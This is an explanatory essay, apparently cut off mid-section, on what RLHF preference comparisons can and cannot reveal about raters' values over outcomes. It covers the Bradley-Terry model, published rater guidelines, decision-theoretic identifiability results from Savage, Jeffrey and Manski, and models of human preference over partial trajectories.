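# What comparisons of AI responses can reveal about the outcomes people value

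## What do human raters compare, and what do they never see?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots. It suits tasks such as writing an engaging story or a tactful reply, where nobody can write down a test of quality but most people can read two attempts and say which they prefer. The people who make these comparisons, usually for pay, are called raters (companies also call them labelers, annotators or crowdworkers).

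Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a symptom is harmless. One reply says it is almost certainly nothing, and the other advises a check-up. A rater reads the question and both replies, picks one, and moves on to the next pair. The rater never learns whether the user was ill, whether they followed the advice, or how they fared.

### From verdicts to scores

OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is still a good guide to the method. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers to prompts (users' questions and requests), and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts by preference. Each ranking was split into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses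 gave 36 pairs. The team used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. In the last step, which used no human labels, the language model generated new responses, the reward model scored them, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring responses.

The bridge from verdicts to scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two replies, and d for B's lead, r(B) − r(A). Then:

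probability that a rater prefers B to A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Put differently, d is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks B over A.

Suppose that 75 out of 100 raters choose reply B, the check-up. The odds are three to one, and the natural logarithm of three is about 1.1, so B should score 1.1 more than A. Fitting finds this lead by minimizing the average penalty over the hundred verdicts. The penalty for each verdict is minus the logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the rater's choice. If A and B score the same, the average penalty is 0.69. If B leads by 3, it is 0.80, because a lead that large gives the 25 votes for A a very low probability. It reaches its lowest point, 0.56, at a lead of 1.1. Real pairs rarely get close to a hundred raters. Ouyang and colleagues used only one for most comparisons, so the network has to combine what it learns from similar prompts.

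Only the difference between two replies' scores matters. As Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so scores of 0 and 1.1 fit the raters' verdicts exactly as well as scores of 50 and 51.1. Because raters compare replies to the same prompt, even adding a different constant for each prompt would change nothing. The scores therefore don't show whether either reply is good in absolute terms, and both could be poor. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by convention, and they chose the average score of their contractors' own sample answers.

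Adding the same constant to every score does not change the trained model. Training usually aims for a high average score minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for drifting away from the starting model. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the known solution: each response's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If reply B scores 1.1 higher than reply A, the odds that the chatbot gives B rather than A triple when β = 1 and rise ninefold when β = 0.5. A constant added to every score multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels.

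The size of a lead depends on how lopsided the raters' verdicts are, not on how much is at stake. The lead is 1.1 whether three in four raters prefer a reply because it could save a life or because it has a better-placed comma.

The Bradley-Terry formula may not describe real raters well. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, call it a successful practice but add that it remains unclear why a model built for matching players in games should suit comparisons of text. The formula also treats each rater's choice as a noisy reading of fixed scores, and the noise is considerable. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and favoured the same response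 in 68% of 75 comparisons.

In the last training step of Ouyang and colleagues' set-up, the language model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a score, and then the episode ends. Nothing that happens after the response affects the score.

### The response and what follows from it

Four things in the symptom example need separate names. The response is the text of reply A or reply B. The user's action is what the user does after reading it. A user reassured by reply A may relax or see a doctor anyway, and a user who reads reply B may book an appointment or put it off for a year. The consequence is what happens in the world because of the response, such as an early diagnosis, a missed illness, a wasted afternoon, or three weeks of needless worry. The rater's guess about the consequence depends on how often the rater thinks such symptoms are serious and how likely the rater thinks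 users are to follow the advice.

Of these, only the response goes into the training data, together with the rater's verdict. The rater's guess isn't recorded. The user's behaviour and the consequence have usually not happened yet, and for many prompts they never will, because nobody will send that reply to anyone.

People still weigh their guesses about outcomes. Lambert traces the idea to the *Port Royal Logic* of 1662, which taught that a person deciding how to act should consider both how good or bad a result is and how probable it is. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives the examples of car buyers, who think about how a model will hold up over the years, and diners, who think about what a dish will do to their health. The same recorded verdict for reply B could come from a rater who dreads a missed illness more than most people do, one who has ordinary fears but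 overestimates how often the symptom is serious, or one who doesn't think about the future and simply finds reply B more professional.

The aim is to recover the rater's outcome-level values, meaning how much the rater values each possible consequence. Economists represent these values with a utility function, which assigns a number to every consequence. A reward model instead assigns numbers to responses.

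### What raters have been told to judge

Labs normally keep their instructions to raters private, as Lambert notes in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*. For InstructGPT, however, Ouyang and colleagues published a long excerpt, which told raters to look for responses that are helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpfulness and truthfulness mostly concern the text: clear language, an answer to the question the user meant to ask, and no invented facts. Harmlessness concerns effects. A response should not cause physical, psychological or social harm, and bad real-world advice counts against it. Raters who were unsure how to weigh two responses with different faults were told to ask "which output is more likely to cause harm to an end user", and to mark a tie if the task gave no clue. In high-stakes domains such as medical advice, extra helpfulness did not make up for a loss of truth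 or safety. For borderline cases, though, the guiding question was which response the rater would rather get from a customer assistant.

OpenAI did ask raters to think about effects, but those instructions governed the final evaluations, so they may have influenced the model much less than the excerpt suggests. When labelling the training data, raters prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness. Earlier in the project, the team had also asked them whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response. The team replaced it with narrower questions that raters could answer from the text, such as whether the response contains violent content or denigrates a protected group. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that their raters could not see the contexts in which a prompt or response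 would appear.

Other instructions focus more on the text, or on the rater's own taste. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic had crowdworkers choose the more helpful and honest of two responses, and told them that "lying isn't helpful". In a separate exercise, the crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Lambert's one-page *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) defined "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Raters who did not know the topic could do some light research or skip the task. The page includes nothing about what a response might lead to.

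The most detailed recent public guidelines come from the chip company NVIDIA. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had raters score each response for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and base their final preference on overall helpfulness. Raters are to weigh errors by how much they matter to the request. In one worked example, about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, a response that names the right team but the wrong date and city should beat one that gets only the date and city right. Raters may use a search engine to check facts, but none of these judgments requires them to make a forecast.

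These raters would not have rated the symptom question, because their guidelines required them to flag any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice and leave it unrated. This is a sensible precaution for a public dataset, but it excludes many of the prompts where a rater's expectations about consequences would most affect the rating. Raters following the InstructGPT instructions, which explicitly mention medical advice, would have rated the question.

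### Feedback in use in 2025 and 2026

More than 6,400 paid raters from 77 countries and regions took part in HelpSteer3-Preference, and Wang and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists for such work. The raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) could consult search engines and leading AI models as they judged. With such help, a rater can find out how often a symptom turns out to be serious, but not what happened to the user who asked about it.

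AI models also act as raters. In the approach Anthropic introduced with *Constitutional AI* (2022), people write principles and a model judges responses against them. AI raters usually agree with human ones. In a test on 300 prompts for *TaP* (2025), AI and human raters agreed in about 80% to 90% of cases, and AI raters agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. But an AI rater sees the same material as a paid human rater, a prompt and two responses, so high agreement may mean that it has learned people's guesses as well as their preferences. According to Lambert, nobody outside the labs knows how much of the newest models' preference data comes from people and how much from AI.

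Automatic checks work differently. A program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, or run tests on code. These checks observe a result, and running code has effects, but only on a test machine. They don't show whether the code later helped or hurt anyone. "Outcome supervision" means feedback on final results, so a correct answer counts as an outcome in that sense even though it isn't a consequence in the world.

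The last source is users themselves. Chatbot companies show some of them two responses side by side and ask which is better, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Whether the clicks are used for training or only for evaluation varies by product. Of all these sources, only users can rate a response after experiencing its consequences, as when someone cooks a recipe and returns to complain. But most users presumably click after reading the response and before doing anything with it. To rate the response by its outcome, the user with the symptom would have to reopen an old conversation weeks later, after getting the diagnosis.

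### Trajectories, returns and identifiability

Reinforcement learning has a vocabulary for events that unfold over time. A state is a situation, an action is what an agent does in it, and a reward is a number for how good that moment is in itself. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions: the user asks, the chatbot replies, the user books an appointment, the doctor finds something or finds nothing. A partial trajectory is a finite piece of such a sequence. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, and the value function gives the return that one can expect from a given state onward. ("Value" in this sense is a forecast. It has little to do with "values" in the sense of moral principles, and Lambert complains that papers on RLHF do not always keep the two apart.)

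In these terms, a rater compares two partial trajectories that both stop when the reply appears on the screen. If the rater judges only those partial trajectories, the verdict depends on the rewards within them. If the rater also looks ahead, it depends on those rewards plus the rater's estimate of what follows, a sum that Van Roy calls the bootstrapped return. The difference is large for the symptom question, because reading a reassuring paragraph gives the user a little comfort at most, and nearly everything the user has to gain or lose comes afterwards, in the part that the rater can only estimate.

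A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, up to changes that do not matter. If raters choose as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, the differences between scores are identifiable, because with enough verdicts the observed odds of raters preferring one response to another converge, and those odds determine the difference between the two scores.

Other quantities cannot be learned from any number of verdicts. In one population, half of the raters always prefer reassurance and the other half always prefer caution. In another, every rater tosses a coin. If each rater judges one pair, both populations produce an even split, and adding more raters would not distinguish them. Raheja and Pochhi cite a general result that pairwise comparisons from a mixed group do not identify the types of rater within it, and that doing so would require rankings of three or more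 responses. Outcome-level values may also be impossible to identify, for a different reason. Two raters who want different things and expect different things can return the same verdict on every pair.

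## Can values over outcomes be recovered from choices between actions?

Economists and statisticians have long faced a version of this problem. They see what a person chooses and want to infer both what the person hoped for and what the person expected to happen. In the best-known positive result, the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that a person's choices determine both under certain conditions. Raters' comparisons fall well short of those conditions, and without them almost any values are compatible with almost any set of comparisons.

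### Savage's theorem

Savage's theory has three ingredients, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates with a walk. A state is a way the world might be that the person cannot control, such as rain or no rain. An outcome is something good or bad that happens to the person, such as a miserable wet stroll. An act assigns an outcome to every state. Walking without an umbrella gives a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains, while carrying an umbrella gives a comfortable stroll either way. The expected utility of an act f is

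U(f) = sum over all states s of P(s) × u(f(s))

where P(s) is the person's probability for state s, and u(f(s)) is the utility of the outcome that f produces in that state.

Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy six axioms, the person chooses as if maximizing U for exactly one probability function P. The utility function u is also unique, except that its zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

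Choices can reveal beliefs as well as values. If someone would rather win a prize when a coin lands heads than when it lands tails, and would like the prize equally in both cases, they must think heads is more likely. Comparing other events with long runs of coin tosses puts numbers on such beliefs. For example, someone who would just as soon bet on rain as on three heads in a row from a fair coin gives rain a probability of one in eight. Once an observer knows the probabilities, they can use gambles to measure utilities. A person who is indifferent between outcome Y for certain and an even chance of X or Z must place the utility of Y halfway between those of X and Z.

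For this to work, the observer has to know which outcome each act produces in each state. The person also needs preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including constant acts, which produce the same outcome in every state, such as a miserable, wet walk in both rain and sunshine. Finally, how much the person likes an outcome must not depend on the state in which it occurs. Otherwise, a preference for betting on heads might only show that money is more useful to them when the coin lands heads.

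### Where comparisons of responses fall short

Chatbot responses can be treated as acts. In the symptom example, the states would specify whether the user is seriously ill and how they react to advice, and the outcomes would be the consequences for the user.

The observer does not know which consequence a response produces in each state. A walker without an umbrella gets wet in the rain, but nobody has written down what reply A leads to when the user is ill, anxious and inclined to put things off. The rater may have a view, which is part of what the observer is trying to find out.

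Raters also compare far too few acts for Savage's method, because they see only responses that a language model wrote to one prompt. The method would need a reply that leads to an early diagnosis if a coin lands heads and to a wasted afternoon if it lands tails. It would also need a reply that leads to an early diagnosis in every state, which no text can do because in some states the user has nothing to diagnose.

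Acts like these are awkward even in Savage's own setting. According to the Stanford entry, outcomes must mention everything that affects their value, so "I drink lemonade" has to become "I drink lemonade in hot weather". The full set of acts then includes one that produces lemonade in hot weather when it is cold. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) shows that just two constant acts are enough, provided the person does not value them equally and the theory assigns utilities only to finite gambles. A set of chatbot replies does not contain even two constant acts.

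Savage's theory also requires states to be independent of the act, but replies influence the world. One of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, implies that a person comparing two acts can ignore any state in which both have the same outcome. Suppose replies A and B lead to the same diagnosis whenever the user sees a doctor, but B makes a visit more likely. By this principle, the rater should ignore the cases in which the user sees a doctor, even though the main reason to prefer B is that it makes those cases more likely. The observer could replace "the user sees a doctor" with a fact that the reply can't change, such as "the user would see a doctor if told to". The Stanford entry objects that an observer who picks states this way must already know which things the person believes to be independent of each other.

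The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* lists the condition that acts have value only as a means to consequences. Raters can violate this condition just by liking one reply's prose.

### Almost any values fit the verdicts

Suppose that unlimited verdicts have determined the scores of a finite set of responses, and that each score equals the rater's expected utility from giving that response. A short proof shows that if we know nothing about the rater's beliefs, we can infer almost nothing from the scores about how much the rater values each consequence.

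Call the scores r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. Take any utility function u over consequences that is not constant, and let c⁺ and c⁻ be its best and worst consequences. Changing the zero and the unit of u does not change the values it describes, so shift and stretch it until u(c⁻) is no higher than the lowest score and u(c⁺) is no lower than the highest. Now suppose the rater believes that response i leads to c⁺ with probability

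pᵢ = (rᵢ − u(c⁻)) / (u(c⁺) − u(c⁻))

and otherwise leads to c⁻. Each pᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and the expected utility of response i is

pᵢ × u(c⁺) + (1 − pᵢ) × u(c⁻) = rᵢ

So u fits every score exactly. Since −u is not constant either, the same construction makes it fit every score exactly too, although it ranks all the consequences in the opposite order.

The verdicts remain unjustified despite some obvious objections. Raters need not be certain about any consequence, because stretching u a little further keeps every probability strictly between 0 and 1. Even if the unit of u is meaningful because the Bradley-Terry model measures it against the noise in raters' choices, the result still holds for every u that spans at least as wide a range as the scores. The result also holds if raters' beliefs must be coherent. If a state is a complete list of what each response would lead to, with the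 entries independent of one another, then one probability function over these lists gives every response the pᵢ it needs. Adding more responses doesn't help, because each new score comes with a new unknown belief about what that response would cause.

In the symptom example, suppose a rater picks reply A, the reassuring one, about 73% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1 in its favour. A benevolent rater who overrates reassurance would choose A at this rate, and so would a malicious rater who hopes the user comes to harm.

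| | Benevolent rater | Malicious rater |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of recovery and of harm | 5 and 0 | 0 and 5 |
| Believed chance of recovery after A and after B | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
| Expected utility of A and of B | 4.5 and 3.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Expected utility of A and of B if the chances of recovery are 0.6 and 0.8 | 3 and 4 | 2 and 1 |

Both raters give reply A a lead of exactly 1. Suppose the true chances of recovery are 0.6 after reply A and 0.8 after reply B. If the raters knew this, the benevolent one would choose B about 73% of the time, while the malicious one would keep choosing A. A chatbot trained on either rater's original choices gives reply A more often, which makes the recovery the benevolent rater wanted less likely.

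Few raters are malicious, so it is reasonable to assume that they prefer recovery to harm. That assumption rules out the reversal, but it doesn't settle how raters trade one consequence against another, which is usually what matters in practice. Suppose a rater thinks that reply B has a 60% chance of causing needless worry, a harm of 2 units, and that reply A has a 1% chance of causing a missed illness, a harm of 20. Reply A's lead is 0.6 × 2 − 0.01 × 20 = 1. A rater who puts the chance of a missed illness at 5% and its harm at only 4 gives reply A the same lead. Both raters prefer recovery to harm, but they disagree by a factor of five about how bad it is to miss an illness.

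### Likelihoods and stakes

Even if raters could compare every act that Savage imagined, with every outcome written out in full, their choices would not separate how likely they think a state is from how much they think is at stake in it.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof. Take the person's probabilities P and utility function u, and pick any other probabilities Q, as long as P and Q both give every state some chance. Define a new utility function for each state:

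uₛ(x) = (P(s) / Q(s)) × u(x)

Multiplying uₛ by Q(s) cancels the Q(s) in its denominator, so every act has the same expected utility as before. One can therefore halve the probability of a state and double the utility of every outcome in it without changing any choice. The frequency of each choice also stays the same, so the strength of raters' preferences does not help separate probability from utility. Savage's probabilities are unique only if utility does not vary with the state. His axioms rule out some kinds of variation but not this kind, since P with u and Q with uₛ produce identical preferences.

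The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the point with currencies. In a version with made-up currencies, a woman is indifferent between winning one crown if an event happens and winning one crown if it doesn't. An observer concludes that she gives the event a probability of one half. But suppose a mark is worth one crown if the event happens and two crowns if it doesn't. If her utility is proportional to the crowns she receives, she is also indifferent between two marks if the event happens and one mark if it doesn't. An observer who offers her bets in marks, and assumes that a mark is always worth the same to her, concludes that she gives the event a probability of one third, even though her beliefs and preferences have not changed.

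*Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that descriptions which fit the same preferences are not always psychologically equivalent, though the observers may sometimes be describing one state of mind in different units. Suppose one rater thinks that 10% of users with the symptom are seriously ill. Another thinks that 2% are, but weighs everything at stake in serious illness five times as heavily (and everything at stake for healthy users about 8% less). They would agree on every comparison, but if both then accepted a medical statistic that put the figure at 5%, they could start to disagree.

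Ordinary evidence would not make the two raters choose differently. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, note that if two such people observe the same event and update by Bayes' rule, they end up with different probabilities but still make the same choices. The raters choose differently when they replace their own probabilities with a common one.

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) adapts an example from letters between Savage and the game theorist Robert Aumann. A man is paralysed by a neurological disease, and his wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If it is then worth three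 times as much to her, the same choice implies that she thinks his chance is only 75%. Savage conceded the point to Aumann: "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

He could accept this because the theory still predicts choices correctly, however it divides them into beliefs and utilities. A company that only wants to predict ratings can accept it too. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, replies that people often want the beliefs for another purpose, as when an investor asks a property expert about future house prices without caring which house the expert will buy. The same goes for values. A system with better medical forecasts than its raters would ideally combine their values with its own forecasts, which requires separating the raters' values from their forecasts in the verdicts they give.

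### Jeffrey's theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that suits conversations better than Savage's. In Jeffrey's theory people have both beliefs and desires about propositions, and an act is simply a proposition that the person can make true, such as "the chatbot sends reply A". Divide a proposition p into the different ways p₁, p₂, … in which it could be true. Its desirability is the average

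Des(p) = sum over i of Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ given p)

The probabilities depend on p, so the theory allows a reply to influence what the user does. It also does not require impossible acts, because people rank only propositions they consider possible.

The tradeoff for these gains is that preferences usually don't determine a unique pair of probability and desirability functions. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that if preferences over a rich enough set of propositions satisfy Jeffrey's conditions, at least one such pair represents them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two probability functions can fit the same preferences and differ on which of two propositions is more likely.

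A small example shows how. Suppose that all a person cares about is whether a patient recovers. Recovery has probability 0.4 and desirability 3, and harm has probability 0.6 and desirability −2. Now give recovery a probability of 0.8 and a desirability of 1.5, and give harm a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of −6. Probability times desirability is still 1.2 for recovery and −1.2 for harm. In general, this change turns a probability P and a desirability D into

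P × (1 + D/3) and D / (1 + D/3)

The new desirability rises whenever the old one does, so both descriptions rank all propositions the same way. But in one the person thinks harm is more likely than recovery, and in the other they think recovery is four times as likely as harm.

In this case the strength of preferences would help. The change preserves the order of desirabilities but not the gaps between them, and under the Bradley-Terry model those gaps determine how often raters choose each option. But the observer would need raters to judge consequences by themselves and mixtures of consequences, as well as responses. James Joyce instead adds conditions on which propositions the person finds more likely, and Richard Bradley extends the preferences to "if … then" propositions. Both repairs use information that comparisons of responses do not contain.

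### What economists do about it

Economists have mostly dealt with the problem by assuming that they know what people believe. In Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, the econometrician Charles Manski criticizes this practice. His clearest example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money and a responder accepts the offer or turns it down, leaving both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had read this as a taste for fairness. Manski considers selfish proposers, who care only about their own payoff, and fair-minded ones, who care equally about both players' payoffs. He combines each with three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. With $100 to share, the best offers are:

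| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% at $0 to 100% at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish.

Researchers usually assume "rational expectations", meaning that people know the true probabilities. Manski finds this "hopelessly optimistic" as a general rule. Young people deciding whether to go to college, for instance, have to estimate what a degree will earn them, which labour economists with large datasets still argue about. A mistaken assumption about expectations can badly distort the inferred preferences. In a simple model of the college decision, a researcher who wrongly assumes that young people take their own ability into account can conclude that they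 don't care about future earnings at all.

In the symptom example, an observer who knows the true chances of recovery (0.6 with reply A and 0.8 with the other reply) could make an even worse mistake by assuming that the rater knows them too. Reply A's lead of 1 would then imply that the rater values recovery 5 less than harm. The observer would conclude that the rater, who is benevolent but misinformed, wants patients to suffer.

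Manski's answer is to measure expectations directly and combine them with data on choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman reached a similar view, disagreeing with economists who hold that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice, which would leave no hidden values to recover. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that the notion of "revealed preference" is unclear and that economists should abandon it. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, restates the central argument that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believed. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado cream, someone who infers that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's later food choices poorly.

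Philosophers including Johanna Thoma have recently defended the behavioural view, partly because it lets economists avoid speculating about psychology. It would also suit a company that treats its reward model as a summary of what raters choose. The wasabi case is still a problem for such a company, because it uses the summary to train a model that will answer new questions for users who may know more than the raters did. Berneman, in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, thinks Hausman did not go far enough, and argues that choices would fail to reveal preferences even if the observer knew the chooser's beliefs.

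### Data that would help

One remedy is to ask raters to compare consequences instead of responses. The malicious rater, if honest, would then reveal a preference for the user to come to harm rather than recover. Gambles with stated probabilities can also measure how much more one consequence matters than another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among such gambles satisfy a few axioms, those preferences determine a utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit. For example, if a rater is indifferent between three weeks of needless worry for certain and a gamble with a 2% chance of a missed illness and a 98% chance of no trouble at all, then the rater considers a missed illness fifty times as bad as the worry.

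This takes the rater's beliefs about chatbots and users out of the calculation, but only if the rater accepts the stated probabilities and the descriptions contain everything that matters. A rater who reads "missed illness" and pictures a fatal cancer is judging a different outcome from one who pictures a treatable infection, so beliefs can still affect the choice. Raters' choices may also violate the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known example from the economist Maurice Allais. In a version with 100 lottery tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, and many of the same people prefer the $2,500 option. No utility function over the prizes fits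 both choices. Even with a perfect measure of what raters value, somebody would still have to forecast what each response leads to.

Manski's remedy would be to keep the comparisons of responses and also ask raters what they expect. If the benevolent rater reports chances of recovery of 0.9 and 0.7, the lead of 1 implies that recovery is worth 1 / (0.9 − 0.7) = 5 more than harm. It is harder to say what known beliefs would settle when there are many consequences, but even this simple case is sensitive to error. If the rater rounded both chances to the nearest tenth, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, so recovery could be worth between about 3.3 and 10 more than harm.

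Rounding is common in surveys of expectations. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, lists it as a weakness, along with beliefs too vague for a precise probability and people confusing what they expect with what they want. Words are no more reliable than numbers, since people mean different things by "very likely". An alternative is to pay raters for accurate forecasts, but their stake in the outcome can again distort their answers. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a political expert who expects a candidate to win and considers this such a disaster that no payment would matter to her if it happened. Her bets would mislead anyone who used them to predict the election.

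Decision theorists have therefore looked for other kinds of evidence. Jacques Drèze studied people who can influence which state comes about, since the effort they put into it reveals something about the stakes. Baccelli (2019) disputes the common view that beliefs can be inferred from choices only when people have such influence. Whether or not that view is right, raters have no such influence, because the reply they click on doesn't change the course of the user's illness.

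Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and others proposed asking for hypothetical preferences instead. A rater might be asked to suppose that 60% of users recover after reply A and 80% after reply B, and then to compare the replies again. The benevolent rater would switch to B and the malicious one would not, so this question distinguishes two raters whom no number of ordinary comparisons of this pair could tell apart. Baccelli argued in an earlier paper that any complete solution must go beyond actual choices in some such way. The method assumes that people can set aside their beliefs, predict what they would prefer if they believed something else, and take the supposition at face value. A rater who privately thinks "but reassurance works better than that" will answer partly from the supposition and partly from their own beliefs.

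Tsakas's proxy method recovers beliefs from bets even when the value of money to the bettor depends on the state. In his example, the paralysed man enters a drug trial with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo, and his wife does not know which he got. The observer has her bet on which it was, once supposing that he recovers and once supposing that he does not. She may value money differently in those two cases. Within either case, though, she has no reason to care which treatment he received, so the value of money cancels out and her odds reveal her beliefs.

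Suppose her bets imply a 25% chance that he got the placebo if he recovers, and a 56.25% chance if he does not. Let x be her overall probability of recovery. The two figures have to average out to the known 50%:

0.25x + 0.5625(1 − x) = 0.5

So x is 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of recovery given the placebo is 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.1. The placebo has no effect, so she would also have believed the probability of recovery was 10% if there had been no trial. Once we know her beliefs, her choices among ordinary bets determine her utilities in each state.

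Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, because it replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. The wife obviously cares whether her husband recovers, but if he does, she probably doesn't care which pill he took. The method also assumes that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, although Tsakas suggests corrections for people who don't. When no trial is available, a prediction from a doctor who has a 50% chance of being a charlatan would serve the same purpose.

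An adaptation for raters might attach a forecast to each reply and tell the rater that the forecast has an even chance of being random noise. The rater would then bet on whether it was noise, once supposing that the user recovers and once supposing that the user doesn't. Raters would have to make these bets for every reply, because they have separate beliefs about what each reply would lead to. Someone would also have to find out whether the user recovered before the bets could be paid, and most of the replies that raters compare never reach a user.

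## What does a reward model learned from comparisons measure?

Much of the theory of reward learning concerns comparisons that give a person more information than a choice between two chatbot replies. For example, a person might watch two short clips of a robot and pick the better one. These clips, called partial trajectories, show some of what the robot's actions lead to, so the person has to guess only what happens after each clip ends. What a learner can infer from the choices depends on how people treat that unseen part.

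### Three accounts of how people choose

Researchers have proposed three main ways a person might score a partial trajectory. The difference between two partial trajectories' scores goes into the Bradley-Terry formula.

partial return = sum over steps of r(s, a)

cumulative advantage = sum over steps of [Q(s, a) − V(s)]

bootstrapped return = sum over steps of r(s, a), plus V(final state)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. In the second formula, V(s) is the return from state s under the best possible behaviour, and Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a first and behaving as well as possible afterwards. The advantage is therefore zero for the best action and negative for any other. Regret is the sum in the second formula with its sign reversed. In the third formula, V is the return the rater expects after the clip ends, even if that expectation is wrong.

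According to *SP3O* (2026), most work still assumes partial return, which leaves out the rater's beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates the problem with the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. Path A takes one step left, to the edge of a grid, and path B takes two steps towards the treasure. A rater will prefer B if they think the left edge is a dead end, but A if they think the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

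For example, suppose the grid is a row of seven cells. The robot starts in the second cell, the treasure in the seventh is worth 10, and each step subtracts 1 from the total.

| Score | Path A | Path B | Preferred path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return, whatever the rater believes | −1 | −2 | A |
| Bootstrapped return, if the rater believes in a dead end | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | B |
| Bootstrapped return, if the rater believes the grid wraps | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | A |
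| Cumulative advantage, if the rater believes in a dead end | −2 | 0 | B |
| Cumulative advantage, if the rater believes the grid wraps | 0 | −3 | A |

Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return give the same leads here because both paths start in the same cell and nothing is random. They differ in what a learner concludes when the rater is wrong. Suppose the learner knows the edge is a dead end, but the rater chooses A because they think the grid wraps.

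A learner that assumes cumulative advantage also assumes that the rater knows the grid. It infers from the rater's preference for going left that there is a large reward there, so the trained robot goes to the left edge and keeps pushing against the wall. This is the same "rational expectations" mistake that made a misinformed but benevolent rater seem to want patients to suffer. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return fits r and V separately. Given enough comparisons of other paths, it attributes the rater's optimism about the left edge to V and the reward for the treasure to r. The robot can then discard V, combine r with its own correct map, and walk right.

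### Which account fits people

Partial return is an implausible account of how people judge clips. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall when the clip ends. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape lowers the reward within its clip, so partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash.

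They also tested the accounts on people. Online workers learned a delivery game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Most moves cost money, reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep loses $50. The workers then compared pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The team scored each account by the penalty that fitting a reward model minimizes, averaged over the verdicts. The average penalty was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. When the team held the difference in partial return fixed, people still tended to prefer the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects.

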